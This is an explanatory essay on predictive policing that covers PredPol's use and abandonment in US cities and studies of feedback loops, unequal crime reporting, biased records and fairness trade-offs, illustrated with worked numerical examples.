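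Records also have to be accurate. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) compared two logs of the time officers spent in PredPol boxes, one based on codes that officers typed in and the other on the location of their cars. For the Devonshire division in 2018, the codes showed 3,877 hours and the car data showed 901. For Harbor, the codes showed 9 hours and the car data showed 373. In January 2019, the car data showed 24,247 visits to boxes across the city, about 74 percent of which lasted less than a minute. The two boxes with the most recorded time contained police facilities, so some of that time was probably not patrol.

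The inspector general concluded that the data were too inconsistent to show whether PredPol reduced crime, and recommended regular public reports and an independent evaluation. By then the Los Angeles police had been using the software for more than seven years.

### Why cities stopped

Los Angeles dropped PredPol in April 2020. BuzzFeed News reported that the police chief, Michel Moore, blamed the pandemic's financial strain, not activists' concerns. Moore cited projected costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020). The inspector general had found a year earlier that the department was getting the software free, so the price had apparently been about to rise. Campaigners had also been protesting at police commission meetings. Solid evidence that the forecasts worked would have strengthened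 the department's case for paying.

Santa Cruz, an early customer, paused its use of PredPol in 2017 under a new police chief, Andy Mills, and in June 2020 became the first American city to ban predictive policing. Mills says in the Los Angeles Times article *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing* (2020) that the method could have been effective if police had used it to work with residents to solve problems, but they used it "to do purely enforcement". As in Shreveport, the problem Mills describes was the police response, which a better formula would not have fixed.

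The ban is conditional, because *Chapter 9.85* (2020) of the city's code lets the council allow a technology that protects civil rights and "will not perpetuate bias". PredPol supported the ordinance and said its software already met the conditions. According to KQED, Mills wanted the ban to last until the technology had been scientifically proven and peer reviewed. A leading statistics journal had published the Los Angeles trial five years earlier, but the trial measured accuracy and crime, not the effect on different communities. *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, lists a ban in Oakland in January 2021 and includes New Orleans, whose council passed an ordinance in December 2020.

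Many smaller departments dropped PredPol because they learned little from its forecasts. Police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, said they didn't need to pay for a system to know about shoplifting at a shopping plaza. The chief in Piscataway, New Jersey, called the software "a useless tool". Of the 38 agencies in the 2021 analysis, only 15 were still customers when The Markup published it, and two of those had stopped using the software. But police in Decatur, Georgia, were satisfied and said that the software, combined with officers' own knowledge, helped them use patrols efficiently.

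### Forecasting after Geolitica

Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to its own patrol software. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought the crime prediction code. It had already acquired HunchLab, a rival forecasting product, in 2018.

Place-based forecasting is still in use, although the product that made it famous is not. In July 2026 the R Street Institute described the most disciplined and transparent forms of place-based forecasting as a natural extension of hot spot policing, and argued that departments should use such tools carefully and confirm that they work. Newark's community groups still use maps from risk terrain modelling. Elsewhere, forecasts are harder to trace because companies have dropped the term "predictive policing" and sell forecasting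 as one feature of a larger platform. In 2022 Geolitica offered the police in San Ramon, California, three levels of service. San Ramon chose the cheapest, which did not include the automated patrol recommendations available at the most expensive level.

Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at American University, predicted in 2021 that this shift would make forecasts harder for journalists and academics to examine. The forecasts were already hard to find. Advocates in at least six cities told The Markup they had not known that their police used PredPol, and the sheriff's office in Calcasieu Parish, Louisiana, refused to confirm that it used the software.

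## Oakland: forecasts trained on drug arrests

The Markup's reporters could see PredPol's forecasts only because of a security lapse. Five years earlier, in *To predict and serve?*, Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016) had taken the equation published by PredPol's founders and run it themselves on drug crime records from Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because health surveys estimate drug use independently of the police, according to their replies to critics in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG. Burglary records can't be checked this way street by street, because victim surveys question too few people in any one neighbourhood.

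### Two maps of drug crime

Lum and Isaac estimated the number of drug users in each grid square of Oakland by combining the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population, an invented list of residents that matches the real mix of people in each part of the city. The estimated rate of use was fairly even across the city, so the map of users mostly follows population density.

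On the 2010 police map, by contrast, drug arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and along International Boulevard, two low-income areas where most residents are not white. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

Critics objected that people do not always take drugs at home, so a map of where users live may not show where drug crime happens. HRDAG replies that most drug use takes place indoors, and that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents were for possession rather than dealing. This answers only part of the objection, because police seldom see what happens indoors. Arrests would cluster wherever people use or sell drugs on the street, even if officers patrolled every area equally. The 200-fold gap therefore shows that the records are a very poor guide to where drug users live, but it does not measure police bias.

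### Whom the forecasts would have targeted

Lum and Isaac used the equation to forecast drug crime for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have flagged each square. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at about 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was roughly the same in all three groups. Low-income households would also have been targeted at disproportionately high rates, though Lum and Isaac give no ratio.

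The ratio of two is an average over the whole city, so it is not directly comparable to the 200-fold gap in arrests. If 10 percent of Black residents and 5 percent of white residents lived in the flagged squares, the ratio would be two even if those squares received every patrol.

The equation has no input for race or income. Anyone could have checked its arithmetic by hand and found nothing wrong, because the distortion was in the dates and places entered into it. Lum and Isaac conclude that such a system "is predicting future policing, not future crime".

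In this first run, patrols did not affect the records. Lum and Isaac then repeated the simulation and added 20 percent to the crimes recorded wherever the forecast sent officers, assuming that officers find more crime where they spend more time. The extra records went into later forecasts, and the predicted gap between targeted and untargeted places became wider than in the first run.

The 20 percent is an assumption, and it limits the effect. Patrols add to the real 2011 records, so they could raise any square's count by at most 20 percent. With the same constants, the square's forecast could also rise by at most 20 percent. A feedback loop could raise forecasts much more if patrols produced all the records.

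### A model with one officer and two areas

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models that case with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. One officer covers two areas, A and B. The urn contains one ball for each past crime record, coloured by area. Every morning someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and the officer goes to the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, a new ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The area the officer doesn't visit gets no new record, even if a crime happened there.

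Suppose the two areas have the same amount of crime, and the officer finds a crime on half of all visits to either. Past patrols have left 60 records for A and 40 for B:

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Records at the start | 60 | 40 |
| Chance that the officer goes there | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of finding a crime on a visit | 50% | 50% |
| Expected new records per day | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Share of new records | 60% | 40% |

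The new records split 60/40 like the old ones, so they appear to confirm that A has more crime. Collecting more data in the same way does not move the split towards 50/50. If the officer instead chose an area each day by tossing a fair coin, the new records would soon show that the areas had equal crime.

The 60/40 split is an average, and chance could make the final split in any one run somewhat higher or lower. If the urn starts with just one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, from all patrols in A to all patrols in B, even though the areas are identical.

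Now suppose that the officer finds a crime on 50 percent of visits to A and 40 percent of visits to B. Area A then has 0.5 / 0.9 of the crime, or 56 percent. If x is its share of patrols, then:

A's share of new records = 0.5x / (0.5x + 0.4(1 − x))

| A's share of patrols | A's share of new records |
|---|---|
| 20% | 24% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 75% | 79% |
| 90% | 92% |

A's share of new records is always higher than its share of patrols, so each batch of records raises its patrol share a little, until A gets every patrol. A does have more crime, but B ends up with no patrols despite having 44 percent of it. Ensign and colleagues prove that the area with the higher rate ends up with every patrol however small the difference is, for example with rates of 11 and 10 percent.

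The proof doesn't establish how long this takes. In the plain urn it takes extremely long, because the old, balanced records slow the feedback loop. If each area starts with 50 records, A's average share of patrols would reach 75 percent only after about 16,000 records, which would take one officer nearly a century to collect.

Real forecasts discard old records, and PredPol's equation used only the past year's. In their simulations, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day. At that rate, A's share in the example would reach about 90 percent in roughly three years. Discarding old records makes the loop much faster here, although it is usually a sensible way to keep a forecast current.

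Ensign and colleagues also tested the urn model on Oakland's data. The area with the most drug records had 609, and a randomly chosen area had seven. Lum and Isaac's estimates imply 3.69 and 2.36 incidents of drug use a day in these areas, so the first area had 87 times the records but only 1.6 times the drug use. Based on its share of drug use, it should have received 61 percent of the patrols, but in the simulation it ended up with all of them. When Ensign and colleagues used PredPol's algorithm instead of the urn, its forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct share.

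### Discounting records from heavily patrolled places

The urn goes wrong because the number of records from an area depends on both its crime and its patrols. Area A produces new records at a rate of x × 0.5, and B at a rate of (1 − x) × 0.4. Ensign and colleagues remove the effect of patrols by throwing some records away. They keep each record from A with probability 1 − x, the share of patrols that went to B, and each record from B with probability x. The rates become:

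A: x × 0.5 × (1 − x)

B: (1 − x) × 0.4 × x

Both now contain x(1 − x), which cancels when one is divided by the other. What remains is 0.5 to 0.4, the true ratio of crime. The correction works even when patrols are very unequal:

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patrols | 90% | 10% |
| New records per day | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Share of records kept | 10% | 90% |
| Records kept per day | 0.045 | 0.036 |

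Area A supplies 92 percent of the new records but 56 percent of those kept, which matches its share of the crime. In the first example, the same rule would keep equal numbers of records from the two areas, and the 60/40 split would gradually even out.

Survey statisticians use a version of the correction that keeps all the data. They divide each record by the chance of observing it, so A's 0.45 records a day become 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5 and B's 0.04 become 0.04 / 0.1 = 0.4. Either way, the correction changes only the data that go into the forecast, so a department could apply it to a neural network or a secret commercial product as easily as to a short equation. With the correction, PredPol's forecasts for Oakland fluctuated around the right share, though they remained noisy.

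The correction needs an accurate account of where officers went, and the two patrol logs in Los Angeles conflict. If the department had weighted drug records by the hours officers typed in, a record from the Harbor division would have counted 431 times as much as one from Devonshire. If it had used the hours from car locations, the Harbor record would have counted only 2.4 times as much.

The correction also assumes that officers behave the same way everywhere. Suppose areas A and B have equal crime, but officers stop twice as many people in A, so they find a crime on 50 percent of visits to A and 25 percent of visits to B. Two-thirds of patrols would eventually go to A, because the correction adjusts for how often officers visit but not for what they do there. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work if records do not track true crime rates in this way.

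### How reported crime weakens the loop

Ensign and colleagues also add reported crimes to the urn, which arrive from both areas wherever the officer goes, and give reported and discovered crime weights that sum to one. With rates of 0.5 and 0.4 and equal weights, A gains 0.25 + 0.25x a day on average and B gains 0.20 + 0.20(1 − x). The patrol share stops moving when A's share of these gains equals x, which happens at 58 percent. Other weights give other results:

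| Weight of reported crime | A's final share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 75% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 100% | 56% (its true share) |

Even a small weight on reports therefore prevents the extreme outcome, and a weight of one half removes most of the error. If the two areas have equal crime, any weight on reports eventually returns an initial 60/40 split to 50/50. These results assume that victims in both areas are equally likely to call the police, which is often untrue.

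PredPol's main reply to the Oakland study was that it did not forecast drug crime. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said this was because drug crime can be "selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers", according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. The table supports this reply. Drug possession belongs near the top because it has no victim to report it, while burglary belongs near the bottom.

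HRDAG answers that the argument applies to any crime whose records are unrepresentative, and that any reasonable model would have made similar forecasts from Oakland's data. That is right in principle, but the size of the error matters. A feedback loop that raises an area's share of patrols from 56 to 58 percent is a minor problem. Oakland is close to the worst case, but it was not purely hypothetical, because a few of the agencies that The Markup studied used PredPol for drug crimes.

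### Records from departments that broke the law

Crime records can be unsound even when drug offences are left out. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) looked for American police forces that had used or developed predictive policing while government investigators or courts were dealing with their corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. They found 13, including Newark, whose crime records the 2026 benchmark used. In nine of them, the forecasting systems had access to records from the period of misconduct.

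Richardson and colleagues often could not confirm that a system used the records available to it, because neither the police nor the vendors would say which records it took in. Their clearest case is a Chicago list that relied heavily on arrest records, but it scored people for their risk of involvement in a shooting and did not forecast places. The study therefore shows that forecasts in most of these cities were at risk of error, but it did not measure that error.

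Its examples do show that misconduct can distort records of crimes with victims. In a survey of retired New York police commanders, more than a hundred said pressure to reduce crime had led some supervisors to manipulate the figures. Some precinct commanders went to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints. In New Orleans, federal investigators found that the police had responded inadequately to violence against women, so a forecast of assaults there could miss places where women were in danger. The Los Angeles police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012, although Richardson and colleagues found no evidence that these errors reached PredPol.

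Planted drugs add false crimes to the record, and discouraged complaints keep real crimes out of it. The correction for patrols would not help with either error, because it counts planted drugs as a genuine find and has no record of complaints that victims never filed.

### Arrests during the Los Angeles trial

The Oakland studies are simulations. The Los Angeles trial, in which chance decided whether officers got a map from the algorithm or from an analyst, made it possible to look at real arrests. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared arrests on the two kinds of days. Their counts for the three police divisions, adjusted for an unequal number of days in North Hollywood, add up as follows:

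| | Analyst days | Algorithm days |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests in the whole divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black, Latino and white shares | 41%, 45%, 14% | 41%, 46%, 13% |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Black, Latino and white shares | 49%, 40%, 12% | 56%, 34%, 10% |

The racial shares did not differ significantly, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Arrests inside the boxes nearly doubled on algorithm days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the higher number of crimes there, and arrests per crime were indeed about the same in two divisions and lower in the third. They disclose that the PredPol co-founders among them were also directors of the company.

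The result is good evidence that switching from the analysts' maps to the algorithm's did not greatly change who was arrested. But the trial was a poor test of the problem in Oakland. Its maps forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars, for which the feedback loop should be weak. Both kinds of days also added to the same police records, so any feedback would have affected both maps, and comparing them could not detect a bias they shared. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, add that the test did not examine where police become concentrated after long use.

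Brantingham and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest, and that they could not tell whether arrests were biased on both kinds of days. They warn that "pessimism may be warranted" if forecasts use arrests or crimes that leave officers more discretion.

The test inside the boxes was also weak because it involved so few arrests. Most of them were in the Southwest division, where the Black share rose from 70 to 76 percent. With 310 arrests in those boxes, even a rise of ten points would barely have been statistically significant.

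Across Southwest as a whole, arrests of white people fell by a third on algorithm days, from 110 to 73, while arrests of Black and Latino people each fell by about 4 percent. A test of Southwest alone gives a p-value of about 0.05, which is borderline by the usual standard for significance. The difference may well be due to chance, since it is easy to find one unusual result when looking through many after the fact. But a later study of PredPol found a similar pattern elsewhere.

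### What patrols did to the records

In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) studied a large American jurisdiction that changed its PredPol settings in November 2019. The day shift's boxes had come from forecasts of assault, robbery, vehicle theft, car break-ins and reports of gunfire. The change added burglary, which moved some of the boxes. The software kept calculating boxes under the old settings but did not send them to officers, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers saw with similar boxes that they did not.

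Serious property and violent crime fell by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes in each shift, from an average of about nine. Recorded traffic incidents appeared to rise, but this result was only marginally significant. Whether patrols raise or lower the next forecast therefore depends on the type of crime. If patrols prevent robberies, fewer are recorded and the next forecast for that place goes down, but if they lead to more traffic stops, a forecast based on traffic records would go up.

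Reports of gunfire rose by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, roughly as much as the average for all boxes. Jabri suggests that officers may have heard shots themselves, or that residents were readier to call when police were nearby. The forecast used these reports as inputs, so the patrols were probably generating some of its data. It may therefore be wrong to assume that every call from the public is independent of patrols.

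Jabri also found a racial disparity in arrests, even though the system's inputs did not include drug crime. In and around the boxes, arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, while those of Black people did not, and the difference was statistically significant. Black people also made up a disproportionate share of the additional arrests in traffic incidents. The estimates are uncertain because Jabri had no data on where officers were and arrests in boxes of this size are rare.

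### Biased searches can lower a forecast

Rambachan and Roth (2019) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that biased records can produce forecasts with the opposite bias. They consider officers who search pedestrians for contraband and need less suspicion to search a Black person than a white one. A model then learns from the results of those searches.

Suppose 100 white and 100 Black pedestrians pass an officer. In each group, 20 people behave suspiciously and half of them carry contraband. Of the other 80, 5 percent do. Each group therefore has 14 carriers. The officer searches only the suspicious white pedestrians but every Black pedestrian:

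| | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| People who passed | 100 | 100 |
| People searched | 20 | 100 |
| Carriers found | 10 | 14 |
| Finds per search | 50% | 14% |
| Finds per person who passed | 10% | 14% |

A model that learns only from searches will rate white pedestrians as the greater risk, because the officer searched them selectively. The more indiscriminately the officer searches Black pedestrians, the lower their predicted risk becomes. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. But if the model counts everyone the officer did not search as carrying nothing, it uses the last row and inherits the officer's bias, rating Black pedestrians as the greater risk.

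Rambachan and Roth checked both results with records of New York street stops from 2008 to 2013. They deleted some of the recorded searches to simulate different degrees of bias against Black pedestrians. As the simulated bias grew, a model trained only on the remaining searches put fewer Black pedestrians in the top half of predicted risk, while a model that counted the deleted searches as having found nothing put more of them there.

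The proof assumes that search results are recorded honestly, so it does not cover planted evidence. It also doesn't show that a model with reversed bias is fair. In the example, both groups carry contraband at the same rate, but neither model's estimates show this.

A forecast of drug crime by place normally falls into the second category. If no officer goes to a square, it has no drug records, and the forecast treats it as free of drug crime. A forecast trained on Oakland's records should therefore reproduce their bias and underestimate drug crime where police seldom go, as Lum and Isaac found.

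An analyst with records of every search could instead forecast finds per search, but the example shows that this can distort the forecast in the opposite direction. An analyst with patrol logs could use finds per hour of patrol, as Ensign and colleagues' correction in effect does, but would still overstate crime where officers search more people per hour. PredPol's equation alone can't support either calculation, because it uses only the types, dates and places of recorded crimes.

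## Bogotá and Baltimore: whether a simpler model is a fairer one

Using crimes reported by victims avoids most of the trouble in Oakland, but only if victims in every part of a city are about equally likely to call the police. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) used survey figures from Bogotá, Colombia, to simulate what happens when reporting rates differ across a city. Their simulation has no patrols or arrests, so a feedback loop cannot cause its errors.

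### Missing reports in Bogotá

Twice a year, Bogotá's chamber of commerce asks about 10,000 residents whether they have been victims of a crime and whether they reported it. In the first half of 2014, the share of residents who had been victims ranged from 5 to 18 percent across the city's 19 urban districts. The share of victims who went to the police ranged from 13 to 33 percent. Applying these rates to the population of three districts gives:

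| District | Residents | Victims in six months | Share who reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 502,000 | 90,400 | 13% | 11,700 |
| Puente Aranda | 258,000 | 36,200 | 32% | 11,600 |
| Kennedy | 1,088,000 | 141,500 | 28% | 39,600 |

Usaquén had two and a half times as many victims as Puente Aranda, but the police would have received almost the same number of reports from each.

Akpinar and colleagues used a self-exciting model to simulate six years of crimes. In each district, they randomly deleted crimes until the number left matched the survey's number of victims, scaled down to save computing time. They treated the remaining crimes as the true crimes. They then deleted most of the true crimes and treated those they kept as the police records. They kept 13 percent in Usaquén, for example, and 28 percent in Kennedy.

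They fitted forecasting models to 1,500 days of these records and tested them on the next 189. Each day the forecast flagged the 50 riskiest cells on a grid of one-kilometre squares, or 5.7 percent of the city. They ran the whole simulation 50 times and fitted the same models to the true crimes for comparison.

A self-exciting model fitted to the true crimes flagged about the right number of cells in every district. When fitted to the reported crimes, it flagged 20.4 percent of the right number in Usaquén and 126.1 percent in Kennedy, where it flagged an average of 3.3 cells too many per day.

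Akpinar and colleagues also looked for the lowest true crime rate at which the model still flagged a cell. This threshold was 2.7 times as high in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15 percent of victims report crimes, as in Kennedy, where 28 percent do. The difference in reporting alone would make it about 1.9 times as high. The rest may come from the measure, which uses the quietest flagged cell in each district. The model flagged almost half of Kennedy on an average day, so a quiet cell was more likely to be included there.

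### The same error from a moving average

The other forecast was a moving average of each cell's past crimes, with more weight on recent days. Few forecasts are simpler, yet it misplaced hot spots in much the same way as the self-exciting model. Both models add up past records and give older ones less weight, so an unreported crime adds nothing to either sum. The test favoured the self-exciting model because a model of the same kind had generated the crimes. The self-exciting model's errors therefore came from the missing reports, not from a poor choice of equation.

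Akpinar and colleagues did not test a black-box model, but a neural network trained on the same reports would have the same gaps in its data. The more accurately it forecast reports, the more closely its forecasts would reproduce those gaps.

The errors did not correspond to how wealthy a district was. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's richest districts and has the city's lowest reporting rate, perhaps because it has more residential burglary and theft, which victims may consider less serious. Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, also has a below-average reporting rate, at 17 percent. The districts with too many flagged cells included middle-class Antonio Nariño and working-class Kennedy.

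American research on crime reporting is mixed too. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study in which Black victims reported 44 percent of assaults by Black offenders, compared with 25 to 33 percent for other racial pairings of victim and offender. Another study found that residents of Milwaukee's Black neighbourhoods became far less likely to report crime after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man. A police force therefore can't use a map of income or race to guess where its records understate crime.

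Crimes can also go unrecorded after a victim reports them. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) gives the example of Kensington, where police tended to reject complaints from white working-class residents, while residents of racially mixed areas were less willing to complain. Both groups end up with low crime counts, but better relations with the public would fix only the reluctance to complain.

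### Dividing by the reporting rate

Akpinar and colleagues tried correcting each cell's forecast by dividing it by the district's reporting rate. The number of flagged cells in most districts came closer to the truth, but the model still often picked the wrong cells.

Suppose two cells in Usaquén have 20 crimes each, and by chance victims report four in the first and one in the second. Dividing by 0.13 gives estimates of 31 and 8. The average is about right, but the first cell now looks like a hot spot and the second looks safe. In Usaquén, the cells flagged by the corrected model had visibly less true crime than those flagged by the model fitted to complete data.

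Akpinar and colleagues conclude that a full correction would need a reporting rate for every cell. The grid has nearly 900 cells, so the chamber's survey would reach about 11 people in each, including one or two victims. Even a district would have only about 60 victims in an evenly spread sample, so its estimated reporting rate could easily be wrong by ten percentage points. The survey also classifies victims by where they live, which may not be where the crime happened.

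### Three forecasts in Baltimore

Semsar and colleagues simulated the police response as well. They used Baltimore's crime records to forecast crime by neighbourhood for 300 days from 1 January 2019, and compared three methods. One was the equation from PredPol's Los Angeles trial. The other two were KDE maps, which stood for ordinary hot spot policing. The short-memory map used only the past month of crime, while the long-memory map started with a year of records, as PredPol did. A person could follow any of the three methods, so the study compared fairly simple models with each other.

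On each simulated day, a program assigned officers to neighbourhoods and decided at random which of that day's crimes they detected. With k officers in a neighbourhood, the chance of detecting a crime there was:

1 − (1 − 0.5)^k

For two officers this is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. In half of the settings, victims also reported 40 percent of crimes, regardless of where officers were. The detected and reported crimes then went into the records for the next day's forecast. If a crime that was both detected and reported counts once, its chance of entering the records is:

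| Officers in the neighbourhood | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection only | 0% | 50% | 75% | 97% |
| Detection and victim reports | 40% | 70% | 85% | 98% |

Semsar and colleagues tried 40 and 400 officers, with and without victim reports, for all crimes and for aggravated assault alone. They ran each of these eight settings 20 times.

Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of the eight settings (87.5 percent). Accuracy here means the share of crimes that officers detected. PredPol also had the smallest racial gap in police share in five settings (62.5 percent) and the smallest racial gap in police relative to crime in six (75 percent). By the final day, however, long-memory KDE was the most accurate in six settings.

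PredPol's bias also grew faster on most measures, although the racial gap in police share usually grew fastest under short-memory KDE. Officers became less evenly spread among neighbourhoods in all eight settings under PredPol, but in only three under long-memory KDE. This is probably because PredPol gives each new crime extra weight for a while, so a detection soon attracts more officers. Long-memory KDE adds each new detection to a year or more of old ones. Semsar and colleagues warn that a longer simulation might reverse their ranking.

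Changing one setting in KDE, a very simple model, improved some measures of fairness and worsened others. Using a longer history of crime data made KDE more accurate and spread officers more evenly among neighbourhoods, but widened the racial gaps.

The direction of the bias depended on the type of crime. Semsar and colleagues call a neighbourhood over-policed if its share of officers exceeds its share of crime. When PredPol used all crimes, most of the neighbourhoods it over-policed most frequently were White, such as Mount Vernon and Canton. When the methods used only aggravated assaults, the over-policed neighbourhoods were Black, apart from Downtown. Black neighbourhoods still received more officers on average in most of the simulations.

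### Four measures of fairness

Semsar and colleagues used four measures. Two compare the average Black neighbourhood with the average White one, one by share of officers and the other by police-to-crime ratio (a neighbourhood's share of officers divided by its share of crime). The other two ignore race and apply the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, to the same quantities. The coefficient is 0 when every neighbourhood has the same amount and approaches 1 when one neighbourhood has everything.

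An invented city shows how these measures can disagree. It has two Black neighbourhoods with 40 and 20 percent of the crime, and two White neighbourhoods with 30 and 10 percent. The police consider three plans:

| | Equal shares | In proportion to crime | Busiest of each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers in Black neighbourhoods | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% | 50%, 0% |
| Officers in White neighbourhoods | 25%, 25% | 30%, 10% | 50%, 0% |
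| Racial gap in police share | 0 | 10 points | 0 |
| Racial gap in police-to-crime ratio | 0.73 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Gini of police | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Gini of police-to-crime ratio | 0.29 | 0 | 0.54 |

Equal shares of police are perfectly fair when measured by police share, but they give the White neighbourhoods many more officers per crime. Sending officers in proportion to crime is fair by officers per crime but unfair by police share. The third plan has no racial gap in police share, even though it leaves half the city without patrols.

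Better forecasting cannot remove this conflict. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, point out that when two groups have different underlying rates, even a model that makes no errors will fail a test of equal outcomes. A city has to choose a measure. Ensign and colleagues chose to allocate police in proportion to crime, so an area with 30 percent of the crime should get 30 percent of the police. That seems reasonable if patrols mainly protect people and the police know how much crime there is. The case for equal shares is stronger if patrols mainly lead to stops and searches, or if the records are poor.

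The police-to-crime ratio is also unreliable on days with little crime. Most neighbourhoods have no aggravated assault on a given day, so Semsar and colleagues add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. If they calculated the ratio daily, as their formulas suggest, its value for a neighbourhood with an officer and no crime depends largely on that constant.

### What the Baltimore simulation leaves out

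Semsar and colleagues found that methods that spread officers more evenly among neighbourhoods tended to be more accurate. Their detection rule makes this likely. If two neighbourhoods have ten crimes each, one officer in each detects ten crimes on average, while two officers in the same neighbourhood detect 7.5. An even spread therefore detects more crime unless crime is very concentrated. The link was clearer with 400 officers, which fits this explanation because more of them share a neighbourhood.

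The rule also assumes that a single officer detects half of all the crimes in a neighbourhood in a day, including burglaries. No patrol detects nearly that many, so the simulated feedback loop is probably much too strong for crimes that officers rarely come across.

The simulation also assumes that victims report 40 percent of crimes in every neighbourhood, which removes the problem that Akpinar and colleagues found in Bogotá. That figure is an average over all types of crime, but the simulation applies it to aggravated assault. The list of "true" crimes also comes from the city's own records, which already leave out most of what victims never reported.

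Finally, patrols in the simulation detect crimes but never prevent any. Jabri found that real PredPol patrols did prevent some, and including this effect in the simulation would weaken the loop.

Semsar and colleagues acknowledge these three simplifications, and their percentages describe only how the methods behave under them. All eight settings also come from one city and one year, so winning in seven of them is weaker evidence than winning in seven of eight cities. The simulation is more convincing as evidence that the direction of bias can change with the data. The researchers recommend that a city run its own simulation before adopting a system.

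### The theory that simplicity creates inequity

In both Bogotá and Baltimore, the data seem to matter more than the simplicity of the model. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) argue in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that simplicity can itself do harm. They consider ranking applicants, for example for college places, by a true score that depends on their features but not on their group. Members of the disadvantaged group are less likely to have the features that earn high scores. They call a rule simple if it lumps together applicants who differ in some features and gives them all the same average score, as a short decision tree does.

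One of their examples is a college that stops reading application essays. In an invented version, 80 advantaged and 20 disadvantaged applicants have good grades. Of these, 60 advantaged and ten disadvantaged applicants also write strong essays. The college has 55 places:

| Rule | Admitted with strong essays | Admitted from disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery among everyone with good grades | 38.5 | 11 |
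| Good grades, advantaged group first | 41.3 | 0 |
| Disadvantaged applicants with strong essays first, then a lottery | 40 | 15 |
| Lottery among everyone with good grades and strong essays | 55 | 7.9 |

The simple rule is the lottery among everyone with good grades. Putting disadvantaged applicants with strong essays first improves both measures. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simple rule has an alternative that is never worse on either measure and is better on both for at least one number of places.

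They also prove that simplifying a model creates a reason to discriminate. In one example, 75 percent of advantaged applicants with good grades write strong essays, compared with 50 percent of disadvantaged applicants with the same grades. A college that ignores essays can therefore admit more strong writers by taking only advantaged applicants. If it read the essays, it would learn nothing more from an applicant's group.

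The last row shows that the most accurate rule need not be the fairest, since it admits fewer disadvantaged applicants than the plain lottery. The rule that improves both columns has to treat applicants with identical records differently depending on their group, which for a crime forecast could mean using race openly.

The proofs cover decision trees and rules that drop inputs and average over what remains, but not weighted sums, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave as an open question. They therefore have little bearing on the lasso, the scorecard or risk terrain modelling. Patrols also differ from college places, because residents may want more patrols for protection or fewer to avoid being stopped. The theory assumes the true score is known, while a forecaster has only records.

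The incentive to use group membership seems relevant to policing. It may explain why demographic inputs helped risk terrain modelling so much in Dallas, where the model had no count of past robberies.

### Penalising unequal patrols

Fairness can also be part of the fitting. In 2018, Mohler, Raje and colleagues, in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, described the more even version of PredPol's algorithm that the company did not adopt. In this version, a cell's background rate depends on its past crime and on how many white, Black and Hispanic people live nearby. Ordinary fitting chooses the constants that make the recorded crimes most probable, which means maximising a quantity called the log-likelihood, L. Mohler and colleagues instead maximise:

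L − χF

F = (p₁ − p₂)² + (p₁ − p₃)² + (p₂ − p₃)²

Each p is the share of one group's residents who live in the 50 flagged cells, averaged over all days. If the flagged cells contain 4 percent of Black residents and 2 percent of each of the other groups, F is 0.02² + 0.02² + 0 = 0.0008. The constant χ sets the size of the penalty for inequality. Mohler and colleagues used 100 million, so this gap would subtract 80,000 from the log-likelihood. The program can avoid the penalty by changing the weights on the three population counts, which moves hot spots to other areas.

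The model was fitted to Indianapolis crime data from 2012 and tested on data from 2013. Without the penalty, Black residents received 1.5 to 2.5 times as much patrol per person as white residents, and the gap for Hispanic residents was wider. With the penalty, patrol levels were nearly equal for robbery and vehicle theft, but both minority groups still received 20 to 35 percent more patrol than white residents for aggravated assault and burglary. The penalty lowered the PAI by 23 to 71 percent, depending on the crime.

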